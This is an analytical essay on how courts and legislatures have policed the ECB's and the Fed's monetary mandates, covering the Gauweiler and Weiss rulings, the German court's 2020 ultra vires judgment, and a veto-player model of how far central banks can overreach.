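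In September 2012 the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a plan to buy the bonds of countries in a rescue programme, mainly bonds with one to three years left to run. It set no limit on how much it would buy, but promised to withdraw an equal sum of money from the banking system. The ECB told the Court that the announcement alone had brought rates down, and nobody in the case disputed this. More than two years later, the ECB had not bought any bonds under OMT.

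Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, was one of the complainants, and more than 11,000 people backed another complaint. The German judges suspected that the ECB was making economic policy, because it tied its bond purchases to the rescue fund's conditions and would help only some countries. They also asked whether buying unlimited amounts of government bonds soon after they were issued would amount to monetary financing.

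In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the *Pringle* test to the ECB's bond-buying programme, examining first its objective and then its instruments. The Court held that making the ECB's interest rate decisions work throughout the euro area serves price stability, and that the ECB's Statute allows it to buy and sell bonds. The programme also had to be proportionate, meaning that it suited its aim and did not go manifestly beyond what that aim required. The judges gave the ECB broad discretion over economic forecasts, but required it to examine the evidence carefully and impartially and to give its reasons.

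In *Pringle* the Court treated bond purchases by the rescue fund, tied to conditions on a country's budget, as economic policy. In *Gauweiler* it held that the ECB could buy the same bonds under the same conditions because its purchases would be monetary policy. The judges called the difference in objectives "decisive". The result is awkward because a government that gets help has little reason to care about the buyer's objective, and neither does a taxpayer who may have to cover the losses.

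The limits on monetary financing were more concrete. The ECB may not buy bonds from investors in a way that has the same effect as buying them from the government. It must therefore wait a minimum period after a government issues a bond before buying it, and must not announce in advance that it will buy or how much. Otherwise investors could buy at auction knowing they could sell to the ECB. The purchases must also leave governments with a reason to keep their budgets sound. The Court thought they probably would, because the ECB could stop buying or sell its bonds at any time and would buy only from countries that kept to their programmes.

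Many of these safeguards came from the ECB. It had shown the Court a draft decision and a draft guideline, and the judges relied on what the ECB said it intended to do. Still, the promises became harder to break once the Court had made them part of the reason the programme was lawful. Hinarejos, in *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme*, summarizes the ruling as finding the programme compatible with EU law as long as the ECB observes certain safeguards in carrying it out.

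The ECB was now free to use the programme. In June 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the Court of Justice's ruling, but set conditions for the Bundesbank's participation that were stricter in places. For example, it required the volume of purchases to be limited from the outset, although the Court of Justice had said that the ECB need not set a figure in advance.

### *Weiss*: purchases on a far larger scale

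The ECB announced the Public Sector Purchase Programme on 22 January 2015, while *Gauweiler* was still pending. Eight days earlier, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had published a broadly favourable opinion on OMT. Unlike OMT, the new programme was meant to raise inflation, which was close to zero, throughout the euro area.

The ECB therefore bought the bonds of nearly every euro country, in proportion to each country's share of the ECB's capital, known as the capital key. By May 2017 these purchases had reached about €1.5 trillion. Another group of more than 1,700 German complainants, led by the economist Bernd Lucke, a founder of the Alternative for Germany party, argued that buying on this scale was economic policy and monetary financing.

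The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2018, using largely the same tests as before, as the commentary *Similar, Therefore Different* points out. Hinarejos (2021) also sees the ruling as consistent with *Pringle* and *Gauweiler*. The complainants' best argument was that the ECB knew it would be making government borrowing cheaper, so this was hardly a side effect. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), the judges answered that a central bank can influence inflation only by affecting the real economy, and that it could not do its job if effects that were "foreseeable and knowingly accepted" counted against it.

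The judges held that the ECB could publish how much it planned to buy each month without breaching the ban on monetary financing, because investors might expect large purchases but could not be sure that the ECB would buy any particular bond. Limits on the share of each bond issue it could buy kept the ECB a minority holder, and the capital key and a minimum credit rating kept it from favouring governments in need of money. The judges also allowed the ECB to hold bonds until they matured and to buy bonds with negative yields.

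The new programme lacked several features that had reassured the judges in 2015. It covered almost every euro-area country and imposed no budget conditions, whereas OMT was limited to a few countries and depended on their budget policies. In *Gauweiler* the Court had accepted that the ECB could choose which countries to help, but in *Weiss* it counted the ECB's inability to choose as a safeguard. The two rulings can be reconciled, since different designs may prevent the same abuse. But the ECB could reasonably conclude that the Court would accept a very large programme if it had credible limits. The ECB stopped adding to its holdings at the end of 2018 and resumed in November 2019, at €20 billion a month.

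### Karlsruhe refuses to follow

The German judges had planned to give their final ruling on 24 March 2020 (Thiele 2020, *Das BVerfG und die Büchse der ultra-vires-Pandora*), but the pandemic delayed it until 5 May. By then the ECB had responded to the crisis by announcing another purchase programme, which the judges said their ruling did not cover.

In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the first time that EU institutions had acted ultra vires, or beyond their powers. The court normally accepts the EU Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law even when it finds it unconvincing, and refuses only if the interpretation is objectively arbitrary. According to its press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), it found the part of the Court of Justice's *Weiss* judgment on proportionality to be "not comprehensible". It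 therefore considered itself free to review the ECB's decisions independently, and found that they too exceeded the ECB's powers.

The two courts disagreed about what proportionality requires. The Court of Justice had asked whether the ECB had made a manifest error or gone manifestly too far. The German judges said the ECB must also identify the economic effects of its purchases and weigh them against the benefit for inflation. In their view, a court that ignores those effects cannot tell whether the bank has moved into economic policy, which allows the bank to "gradually expand its competences on its own authority".

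They said the purchases lowered governments' borrowing costs, took risky bonds off banks' books, reduced the return on savings, affected house prices and kept unviable companies in business. They also said that the larger the programme grew, the harder it became for the ECB to stop without endangering the euro.

The ECB's decision had not discussed most of this. Its preamble, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018), calls the programme "a proportionate measure" and explains why inflation was too low and other tools were not enough. It does not mention savers or house prices. The Court of Justice had found that the ECB weighed the interests involved, but its example was the risk of losses to the central banks.

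The German judges wanted the ECB to consider pensions and rents, although it has no mandate for social policy. Their answer was that a bank can consider an effect without having the power to pursue it as a goal, which seems right. They did not say how much harm to savers would be too much for a given rise in inflation, and it is hard to see how a court could work that out.

The German court objected only that the ECB had not shown its reasoning, so it did not have to review the substance of the ECB's decision. *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making* (Egidy, 2021) describes this as a procedural approach and notes that the judges left open whether they might review the substance in a future case. The Court of Justice had already required careful examination and adequate reasons in *Gauweiler*, and the German court was asking for a stricter version of those requirements.

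On monetary financing, by contrast, the German judges followed the Court of Justice. They doubted that some of the safeguards worked in practice, partly because the ECB published its plans and could hold bonds to maturity. But they found no manifest breach of the ban, because the ECB bought no more than 33 per cent of any one issue, followed the capital key and required a minimum credit rating.

A larger question was who has the last word on the limits of EU power. Höpner (2020) argues that it makes no sense to place one court above another when the extent of the EU's powers is in dispute. The argument has some force, because an EU court that alone decides how far EU powers reach can enlarge them. But if every national court could decide, an ECB programme might be lawful in France and unlawful in Germany, which would make a single monetary policy unworkable. The German judges acknowledged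 this danger in their ruling. Three days after the ruling, the Court of Justice said in a statement that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law.

### How the conflict ended

The German court ruled that after no more than three months the Bundesbank could no longer take part in the programme, unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing in a comprehensible way that the economic effects were not disproportionate. Without that decision, the Bundesbank would also have to plan the sale of bonds it already held. Bündnis Bürgerwille's *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)*, a page from a group behind the complaints, predicted that the ECB would struggle to justify itself and could no longer judge its own reasons.

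The ECB met the demand without much trouble and without formally recognizing it. Its president, Christine Lagarde, stressed that the bank answered to the European Parliament and the Court of Justice. In early June 2020 the Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its bond purchases, and it published an account of the discussion later that month. The ECB also sent documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and the Bundestag.

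On 2 July a broad majority in the Bundestag declared itself satisfied. Its resolution did not go through the effects the judges had listed. The government agreed with the Bundestag, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds.

Some of the complainants then asked the constitutional court for an order to enforce its judgment. They argued that the ECB had not done what the court required, and they wanted to see the confidential documents. According to a Bundestag paper, the judges rejected the requests on 29 April 2021 and published their order on 18 May. As Euronews (2021) reported, they found that the government and the Bundestag had "substantially addressed and appraised" the ECB's decisions, including its assessment of proportionality.

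In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faulted the government and the Bundestag for failing to question the ECB. A year later it left those two institutions largely free to decide whether the ECB's answers were good enough. Outsiders could read the published account but not the confidential documents, so they could check only part of the reasoning.

The European Commission still opened an infringement procedure against Germany in June 2021, the first step towards suing a member state for breaking EU law, because the ruling had denied the authority of the Court of Justice. It closed the procedure in December 2021, after Germany had formally recognized the primacy of EU law, accepted that only the Court of Justice can review the legality of EU acts, and promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding. Those means are unclear, since a German government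 cannot tell the constitutional court how to rule.

The German judges still claim the power of ultra vires review but have used it cautiously. In December 2022 they rejected challenges to Germany's part in the EU's €750 billion pandemic recovery fund, while expressing some reservations, according to The Local's *Court turns down AfD-led challenge to Germany’s spending in pandemic* (2022). That case was about EU borrowing, but it could have led to another clash with the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

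### The pandemic programme

The Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme, which the ECB announced in March 2020, raises harder legal questions than its 2015 predecessor. The ECB gave itself more freedom in the new programme and set aside some of the limits that the German judges relied on a few weeks later.

| Feature | OMT (2012) | Public sector programme (2015) | Pandemic programme (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
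| Whose bonds | Countries in a rescue programme that could still borrow from investors | Countries with a minimum credit rating, with some exceptions | All euro countries, including Greece through a waiver |
| Split between countries | According to need | Capital key | Capital key as a guide, with deviations allowed |
| Limit on share of one issue | None announced | 33 per cent for most bonds | The 33 per cent limit did not apply |
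| Remaining life of bonds | Mainly 1 to 3 years | 1 to 30 years (from 2017) | 70 days to about 30 years |
| Purchases | None by the time of the 2015 ruling | About €2.1 trillion by November 2019 | About €1.7 trillion by March 2022 |

A constitutional complaint against the pandemic programme, filed by Markus Kerber, a finance professor in Berlin, was pending in May 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on it by early October 2026. The complaint may have ended without public notice, because the court can decline to hear a case without giving reasons. There is also no sign that a 2025 or 2026 ruling in Luxembourg or Karlsruhe has changed the limits of the ECB's monetary mandate.

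The emergency gives the ECB a good defence, since a fixed formula would have sent most of the money to countries whose markets were calm. But if the 33 per cent limit and the capital key kept the earlier programme from being monetary financing, the ECB would need to show what replaced them. It could point out that the programme was temporary and capped, first at €750 billion and eventually at €1.85 trillion. It is unclear whether the German judges would have accepted this.

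The same uncertainty applies to the Transmission Protection Instrument, which the ECB announced in July 2022. It would let the bank buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs had risen without good economic reason. It resembles OMT, but instead of requiring a rescue programme, the ECB would consider whether the country follows the EU's budget rules and has sustainable debts. The ECB would therefore judge for itself much of what finance ministers would have negotiated under OMT. The judges in *Gauweiler* had counted OMT's rescue conditions as a safeguard.

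### No legislature answered

None of these rulings led to legislation on the ECB's powers. The Council did not further define the ban on monetary financing, and Parliament and the Council did not add conditions on bond purchases to the ECB's Statute. The judges in *Gauweiler* cited the preamble to the Council's 1993 regulation, but had to work out the test themselves.

Eleven governments submitted arguments in *Gauweiler* and six in *Weiss*, telling the judges what the treaties meant, but they took no further action. The Bundestag did vote in July 2020, but only to say that the ECB's explanation was sufficient.

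Because legislators cannot override the Court's interpretation of the treaty, it is almost as hard to change as the treaty itself. To correct a misreading of Article 123, governments would have to amend the treaty unanimously or wait for the Court to change its mind. Between 2012 and 2021 the only serious challenge to the Court's reading came from another court, which could object but could not rewrite the treaty. None of the four rulings therefore resolves de Boer and van 't Klooster's complaint that elected politicians never clearly authorised the ECB's new role.

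### Restraint or ratification

On one view, the courts kept the ECB within bounds. The ECB has had to explain its programmes to judges, and the safeguards it offered became conditions of legality. When it designed its 2015 programme, it knew that the Court would probably examine the details, and it included a waiting period, limits on its share of each bond issue and a fixed split between countries. The ruling of May 2020 also seems to have had a lasting effect, as the ECB committed in its 2021 strategy to assessing the proportionality and side effects of its monetary policy decisions.

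On the other view, the courts mostly approved what the ECB had already decided to do. The Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2016), a German foundation that favours free markets, published a study by its academic advisers arguing that *Gauweiler* dismantles the limits of the mandate and seriously weakens the ban on monetary financing. A more sympathetic case note, *Outright Monetary Transactions and the stability mandate of the ECB*, argues that the debt crisis forced a wider idea of stability on a currency designed around stable prices, and that the Court had to adjust to this in *Pringle* and again in *Gauweiler*.

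The record fits the second view better. In eight years the ECB went from a plan to buy the bonds of a few countries, which it never had to use, to buying trillions of euros of bonds from all of them. Neither court stopped any purchases, though the German court objected more strongly and obtained an explanation. The list of safeguards also changed with each programme, which suggests that the ECB designs what it needs and the judges then look for enough limits in the design.

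The first view could still be right, however, because nobody outside the ECB knows which purchases its lawyers ruled out. A promise to buy one government's bonds right after each auction, at any price that government chose, would almost certainly fail the *Gauweiler* test, and the ECB has never tried anything like it. The courts have probably influenced how the ECB buys bonds more than how many it buys.

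EU judges have been more willing to intervene when they did not have to second-guess an economic forecast. The ECB lost the dispute over the location of clearing houses, in which a government sued it directly and the judges only had to decide whether its Statute covered securities clearing. In 2019 the Court of Justice annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of his alleged corruption. As in the American case of Lisa Cook, the judges could protect a central banker's job without deciding anything about monetary policy.

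## How far a central bank can stray before someone corrects it

A central bank that takes a power outside its mandate keeps it until someone takes it away. In the United States, Congress and the President can do so with a new law, while in the European Union the task falls mostly to courts. Political scientists have a crude model of how much room this leaves a central bank to stray. It explains why that room depends less on how many people can block a change than on how much their preferences differ.

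### The veto-player model

The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the model and the term "veto player" in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he defines the "winset" as all the alternatives that every veto player prefers to the present policy. When the winset is empty, the policy stays, even if most people dislike it.

The arithmetic is easiest on a line. Suppose each veto player *i* has a favourite policy *vᵢ* and always prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. A new policy *y* can then replace the present policy *x* only if

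|*y* − *vᵢ*| < |*x* − *vᵢ*| for every veto player *i*.

L is the lowest of the players' favourite policies and H is the highest. If *x* lies between them, the players can't all agree to change it, because raising it moves it further from L and lowering it moves it further from H. If *x* is above H, they can agree to lower it, and if it is below L, they can agree to raise it. A policy therefore survives exactly when L ≤ *x* ≤ H.

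Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001), apply this reasoning to agencies and courts. They assume that the agency or court first decides what the law allows, and that the legislature then chooses whether to overrule it with a new law. An agency that wants more power than any veto player would give it will go only as far as H. If its preferred position lies between L and H, it gets what it wants.

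This result requires that everyone knows what everyone else wants, that the dispute has a single dimension, that legislators can easily watch the agency and pass a law, and that the agency dislikes being reversed enough to avoid it. These are strong assumptions, and central banks fit some of them badly. For instance, most of the Fed's legal advice is secret, so members of Congress often cannot tell how far its lawyers think it may go.

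Legislatures can also try in advance to keep agencies from becoming autonomous, by writing tighter laws or threatening to use the courts. Tsebelis and Garrett cite a 1990 article by John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan, among other work, for this point, but respond that legislators who disagree about policy will often disagree about the restrictions too. Selin and Clouser McCann (2026) model a sequence in which Congress delegates to an American agency, the agency acts and litigation follows, so that Congress can use the courts for oversight. Lawsuits over the Fed's monetary policy rarely succeed, because almost nobody has standing to sue.

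### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to rate the breadth of a central bank's powers. A bank at 0 may only issue currency, and a bank at 10 may buy anything and lend to anyone. The bank in this example wants to be at 9.

Suppose that in the United States the House wants policy set at 4 on some scale, the Senate at 5 and the President at 6. If the central bank sets it at 9, all three would prefer 6, so they can agree on a law to lower it. A House that controlled the drafting could get 4, because the President would accept anything above 3, which is as far below 6 as 9 is above it. The bank does better to choose 6, because the President will veto any cut from there.

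Suppose the European Union's member states prefer policies ranging from 2 to 8. The bank can go as high as 8, because the state at 8 will refuse to ratify anything lower. If a court accepts any reading of the mandate from 3.5 to 6.5, a bank at 8 would lose its case, so it stops at 6.5. The states cannot undo that result, because 6.5 lies between 2 and 8 and at least one of them will object to any change.

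But courts make mistakes. Suppose the mandate, correctly read, allows 5, and a court wrongly rules that it allows only 3. The American veto players at 4, 5 and 6 all prefer 4 to 3, so they can override the court with a new statute. In the European Union, the state at 2 prefers 3 to anything higher, so it blocks every increase, and the wrong ruling stands until the court reverses it.

| Situation | United States | European Union |
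|---|---|---|
| Veto players' favourite points | 4, 5 and 6 | From 2 to 8 |
| Furthest the bank can go with no court | 6 | 8 |
| Furthest it can go if a court accepts 3.5 to 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| After a court wrongly sets the scope at 3 | Congress and the President can raise it to 4 | It stays at 3 |

With these numbers, the European court almost makes up for the difficulty of amending the treaties. This result depends entirely on where the court's upper limit lies, and the Court of Justice has accepted different safeguards as sufficient for each of the ECB's programmes. If the real limit rises as the programmes grow, the figure of 6.5 makes the European arrangement look better than it is.

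### The spread of the veto players

In the example, 27 states with preferred positions from 2 to 8 leave the bank as much room as two states would, one at 2 and one at 8. Tsebelis calls this absorption, because the players in between add nothing to the vetoes at the ends. Dezernat Zukunft's count of 68 political bodies is therefore a poor measure of how hard the ECB's mandate is to amend. A 28th member state would make the mandate harder to amend only if it wanted narrower or broader powers for the bank than every existing member does.

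How far an agency can stray also depends on how many votes it takes to overrule it. Tsebelis and Garrett place seven governments at points 1 to 7 on a policy scale. If the governments must be unanimous, any policy from 1 to 7 survives. If five of the seven can pass a law, which was roughly the Council's threshold when they wrote, only policies from 3 to 5 survive. A policy at 6, for example, would not survive because governments 1 to 5 all prefer a lower number and have enough votes to pass one. With a simple majority, only 4 survives, so the agency has no room to stray.

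In the invented example, where seven states are evenly spaced from 2 to 8, the five-sevenths rule would leave a range from 4 to 6, the same as the American range. So in the model, the ECB has less room under its Statute's article on market operations, which a majority can amend, than under the treaty's ban on monetary financing.

Tsebelis points out that a court may be able to choose whether to rest a ruling on the constitution, which makes it very hard to overturn, or on a statute, which leaves legislators free to change the law. If the Court of Justice held that the Statute did not authorise some kind of purchase, legislators could authorise it by majority, but they could not do so if the Court held that the purchase broke the treaty's ban.

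The Senate's 60-vote rule makes the American range wider than it appears with three points on a line. Suppose 41 senators want the Fed's powers at 7 or higher. They can block any bill that cuts from 7, even if the House, the President and most of the Senate want less, so the bank can go to 7. The range is also wider because legislating takes time that members could spend on something else. If each veto player acts only for an improvement of at least one point, the bank can get almost to 7 even without a filibuster.

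Bargains across subjects, by contrast, make policy easier to change. Congress banned a digital dollar in a housing bill, and members' views on central bank digital currencies were probably not their main reason for voting yes. The model places positions on a single line for one subject, so it leaves out such deals and makes policy look harder to change than it is. EU governments can also trade across subjects when they revise the treaties, but all of them must accept the package.

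### Evidence on veto players and central banks

Political scientists have mostly used the model to ask how well a central bank resists politicians. Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments*, argue that an independent central bank needs several veto players around it to be effective. In the model, this is because L and H are the same point when there is only one veto player, so a government that dislikes an interest rate can rewrite the bank's law. Keefer and Stasavage do not expect the number of veto players to have this effect on a fixed exchange rate, a promise to hold the currency's value against another currency.

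*The limits of delegation* argues that extra veto players make a government's promises more believable, but that the size of this effect depends on who controls the agenda, how uncertain people are about the status quo, and whether the veto players have handed the decision to an independent agency.

Among the studies Tsebelis summarises, Susanne Lohmann's found that the Bundesbank was more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of the German parliament. Daniel Treisman looked at inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal systems, which usually have more veto players, tended to keep the inflation rates they already had. Inflation stayed low in rich federations and high in developing ones. Both results fit the model, and Treisman's is a reason not to assume that a mandate is good because it is hard to change.

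In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that judges and officials become more independent when veto players multiply or move further apart. Until the mid-1980s, governments in the Council decided almost everything unanimously, and the Court of Justice drove much of European integration. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the Court became less activist once majority voting arrived. But majority voting did not affect the Court's reading of the treaties, which governments can still override only unanimously, and the ECB's bond cases were about the treaties.

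The model describes how far judges could go without being reversed, but American judges have stopped well short of that limit with the Fed. Tsebelis explains the Supreme Court's rulings on school segregation and abortion partly by the difficulty of passing laws in Congress. The same difficulty left judges free to set the Fed's limits, and they mostly declined to do so.

The Court of Justice may also have less freedom than it has in the model. Tsebelis and Garrett note that governments can refuse to comply with a ruling, and cite Bernadette Kilroy's finding that the Court tended not to rule against the stated views of certain coalitions of governments. If that still holds, the eleven governments that filed arguments in *Gauweiler* may have put political pressure on the Court as well as giving it legal advice.

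Gilardi (2007) compared the legal independence of central banks and regulatory agencies in Western Europe and found a pattern that casts doubt on the standard explanations for delegation, including those based on credibility and policy stability. More fundamentally, none of the studies in this literature measures whether central banks exceeded their mandates. They treat a central bank's freedom from politicians as what makes its promises believable, but the same freedom would let it exceed its mandate.

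### How long a correction takes

Dates are easier to find than measures of overreach, so the table counts calendar months from the month a central bank acted or announced a programme to the month Congress or a court responded.

| What the central bank did | Response | Months | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue of AIG, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 | AIG still owed the Fed money |
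| Pandemic lending programmes, March 2020 | Congress closed them, December 2020 | 9 | Yes, though the Treasury had declined to extend most of them |
| ECB's Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), September 2012 | *Gauweiler*, June 2015 | 33 | Available but never used |
| ECB's public sector purchases, January 2015 | *Weiss*, December 2018 | 47 | Yes, with net purchases about to pause |
| The same purchases | German constitutional court, May 2020 | 64 | Yes |

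Congress responded faster in both of its cases than the courts did in any of theirs. Counting from March 2015, when the ECB's purchases began, would shorten the last two figures by only two months. The comparison still needs care because the responses did different things.

Dodd-Frank did not change the AIG loan, which the company repaid in January 2011. The Fed's broad crisis facilities had stopped making new loans by the time the Act passed, so Congress was writing rules for the next crisis. In December 2020 Congress did stop programmes that were still running, the only case in the table where anyone did. But it had voted money for those programmes in March, and no court had found them unlawful, so Congress was withdrawing its consent more than correcting overreach.

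The Court of Justice approved what the ECB had done in both *Gauweiler* and *Weiss*, so the 33 and 47 months are how long it took to get a ruling. A ruling against the ECB in *Weiss* would have come about three weeks before the ECB paused its net purchases, when the central banks already held roughly €2 trillion of bonds. The German court did find a breach, but the purchases continued.

Much of the delay came before the cases reached Luxembourg, while complaints were being filed and heard in Germany. The German judges referred *Gauweiler* in January 2014 and *Weiss* in July 2017, and the Court of Justice took 17 months to decide each. Suing the ECB directly is not necessarily faster. When the United Kingdom did so over the location of clearing houses, about 44 months passed between the ECB's policy of July 2011 and the judgment that annulled it in March 2015.

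American courts are no quicker when they do take a case. The 2025 ruling against the Fed's limit on debit card fees came about fourteen years after the Fed issued the rule. The table does not show whether legislators or judges are generally faster.

The table also leaves out every case in which nobody responded. The Fed announced its first large purchases of mortgage securities in November 2008, and in the nearly 18 years since, Congress has not passed a law about their scale or purpose. Court challenges can also go undecided for years. Letzler and Waibel reported in 2025 that a German challenge to the ECB's pandemic purchases, which began in 2020, was still pending. They thought the outcome might have little practical significance because the programme had ended in 2024.

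Most of these cases come from crises, because the Fed and the ECB stretch their powers most when markets are failing. Congress is more likely to amend the Federal Reserve Act after a downturn than in calm times, so twenty-two months and nine months are probably close to the fastest it can respond. Four programmes are also far too few to support an average.

There is also no agreed measure of overreach. Ostrowski notes that commentators have variously placed the Fed's recent actions near, at or past the edge of its legal authority. She cites Menand's argument that as many as seven of the Fed's pandemic credit facilities were in tension with a condition in section 13(3). In Europe, two courts examined the same purchases and disagreed about whether the ECB had exceeded its powers. Without a shared standard, a quick response might correct an error or make a new one.

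In the model, if everyone knows where everyone else stands, the bank goes as far as the veto players will tolerate, and no law follows. A reversal happens only when the bank misjudges what they will tolerate or an election changes it. Alan Greenspan's caution over an inflation target in 1996, for instance, led to no legislation. This makes the record even harder to interpret, because a lack of legislation could mean that the bank is tightly bound or that it has nothing to fear.

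### Two kinds of error

Whoever polices a central bank's mandate can err by letting the bank keep a power that the mandate does not cover or by forbidding something that the mandate allows. A rule that makes one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a similar tension between the capacity to change policies when necessary and to sustain them when desirable. Tsebelis says that whether people should want stability depends on whether they like the status quo.

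In the worked example, where the correct reading was 5, the American arrangement limits errors to one point in either direction. The bank can overreach only as far as 6, and a ruling that is too narrow can last only if it is no lower than 4. In the European Union, a wrong ruling can last if it falls anywhere from 2 to 8, up to three points off in either direction. The outcome there depends on the court ruling correctly, because the states cannot repair its mistakes.

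In practice, the American system usually errs by letting overreach stand, because almost nobody can sue over monetary policy and 41 senators can block a bill to remove a power, even one that most of Congress supports. The opposite error, stopping the Fed from doing something its mandate allows, is rare because judges hardly ever block the Fed, and Congress can correct them when they do. If Congress itself forbids something useful, that is bad policy but not a misreading of the law, because the mandate no longer allows it.

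The ECB runs a greater risk of having a lawful act blocked permanently. This has not clearly happened, though the German judgment of May 2020 came closest. If the ECB's explanation had not satisfied the Bundestag, the ECB would have had to continue its bond purchases during the pandemic without the Bundesbank, which holds about a quarter of its capital.

European judges can also entrench overreach. If *Gauweiler* was wrong, as its critics in Germany maintain, governments would need unanimity to correct it, and the states whose borrowing costs the ECB holds down have little reason to agree. European courts have mostly approved the ECB's actions, so anyone who thinks the ECB has gone too far will see the same error in Europe as in the United States, but with a court's approval.

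If a court blocks a lawful rescue during a panic, banks may fail within days, and no later judgment can bring them back. The harm from overreach usually builds up slowly, through losses for taxpayers, distorted prices and habits that are hard to break. A court that takes 33 months and lets the programme run in the meantime is unlikely to cause a panic, but it lets the central bank do what it wanted for nearly three years. Slow review therefore tends to let overreach stand, even when the judges are strict.

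Section 13(3) shows how a legislature can make a central bank easier to stop. In the model, the bank acts first, and everyone else must agree to stop it. For emergency lending, the Fed first needs the Treasury Secretary's approval, so the Secretary alone can block it, as Steven Mnuchin did when he declined to extend most of the pandemic facilities. A Treasury Secretary could also refuse a lawful and badly needed loan at the height of a crisis, and a court would be unlikely to hear the case in time.

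## Arguments for legislatures, for courts and for combining them

Too few corrections are on record to show who should police a central bank's mandate. So scholars have mostly argued about what entitles unelected officials to their power, and whether that entitlement can come from elections, a treaty or a court.

### Objectives set by elected politicians

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, made the case for legislatures in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. He argues that politicians should hand a task to independent officials only after setting a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. An inflation target of 2 per cent meets this condition because anyone can compare it with the published inflation rate, whereas officials told to keep the financial system healthy can nearly always claim to be doing so.

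Tucker also wants elected politicians to keep the large decisions about who gains and who loses. *The Constitutional Money Problem*, by the law professors Galle and Huq, reports his suggestion that the Fed may breach the separation of powers when it controls what the government pays to borrow, since Congress cannot give away basic choices about taxing and spending. Galle and Huq think this goes too far where the cost to the government is a side effect of steering inflation, as it often is when the Fed pays banks interest on their reserves. They find Tucker more persuasive where the Fed picks a tool for other reasons. The Fed has defended interest on reserves partly by arguing that an alternative would act as a tax on banks, and whether to impose such a tax is the kind of choice Tucker would leave to Congress.

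De Boer and van 't Klooster ask what happens when a mandate does not specify what to do. They distinguish democratic authorisation, in which voters and their representatives decide beforehand what officials may do, from accountability, in which the same people judge the results afterwards. The ECB's authorisation depended on a theory that was popular when governments negotiated the Maastricht Treaty. It held that monetary policy cannot raise output for long, that only one level of interest rates suits the economy's potential, and that finding that level is a technical job. If the theory were right, a short mandate would be enough, because the bank would have no political decisions to make.

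The crises after 2008 forced the ECB to make choices that the theory had not covered. When investors panicked about government bonds, it could buy the bonds or risk the break-up of the euro. When its interest rate was near zero and inflation was still too low, it could invent new tools or lower its inflation target. The treaties do not specify which option to take, which leaves the democratic authorisation gap that de Boer and van 't Klooster describe. An act in this gap is not necessarily ultra vires, because the ECB may have the legal power to buy bonds even if no elected body ever decided that it should use the power in this way.

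Ordinary interest rate decisions can involve political choices too. In 1992 the Bundesbank raised rates because it feared inflation after German reunification. In de Boer and van 't Klooster's account, the increase brought down Europe's system of linked exchange rates and pushed much of the EU economy into recession.

They argue that judges cannot close the gap. Judges who defer, as the Court of Justice mostly did, leave the central bankers' choice in place, while judges who weigh the economic effects themselves replace it with the choice of another unelected body. A trial is also a poor way to hear from everyone affected by monetary policy. In *Weiss* the German court's experts were mainly conservative German economists and representatives of the financial industry, and the judges concentrated on harm to savers and pensioners. The historian Adam Tooze compared this to asking only oil companies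 about a carbon tax.

De Boer and van 't Klooster do credit the German judges with bringing the political choice into the open. In its account of the June 2020 meeting, the ECB acknowledged that "different weights might be attached to the benefits and side effects of asset purchases". That admission makes it hard to argue that the decision was purely technical.

The main difficulty with relying on elected bodies is that they often don't decide. EU ministers could define the ban on monetary financing more precisely by majority vote, but have not done so since 1993. In a panic, the bank's officials will have to decide for themselves, regardless of who had the better right to. Tucker's condition is also hard to meet for emergencies. Congress could not specify every future crisis, so it allowed emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and left the Fed to judge when those existed.

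### Keeping the mandate out of the government's reach

If a central bank's mandate can be amended, the bank is exposed to pressure from the government of the day. Suppose a lender buys a government bond that pays 4 per cent a year and expects inflation of 2 per cent, for a real gain of about 2 per cent. If the government then lets inflation rise to 6 per cent, the lender loses about 2 per cent a year in real terms, and the government repays its debt in money that buys less. The next lender will demand a higher rate to cover that risk. If a government can rewrite the central bank's instructions whenever it has the votes, lenders have reason to worry even while inflation is low.

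A simple promise does not protect lenders well. In 1935 the Supreme Court considered bonds that the US government had promised to repay in gold before Congress cancelled the promise. Eight of the nine justices thought that Congress could not simply break its word to lenders, but the bondholder recovered nothing. Galle and Huq conclude that an independent central bank protects lenders better, because the officials who would be tempted to use inflation no longer control it.

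Galle and Huq also argue that a central bank without secure legal protection has to look for political allies. The Fed's natural allies are the banks it supervises, and it may have to keep their support with generous loans or lenient treatment. Galle and Huq therefore want an "extra layer of parchment protection" from the Constitution, along with clearer legislation. Defenders of the ECB's treaty can take this argument further, because Congress can repeal even the clearest statute.

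The Bundesbank is an awkward case for the argument that a central bank needs a mandate the legislature can't easily change. It was the model for the ECB's independence and had a strong reputation for fighting inflation, yet its mandate rested on an ordinary federal law that the German parliament could have amended. Public dislike of inflation probably protected it more than the legal rank of its mandate did.

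Entrenchment also preserves ideas that later governments may reject. In *Law and monetary policy*, Mendes writes that the EU treaty perpetuates a monetarist view of the economy and so favours particular outcomes when public interests conflict. A government that disagrees has to persuade every other government before it can act on its own view.

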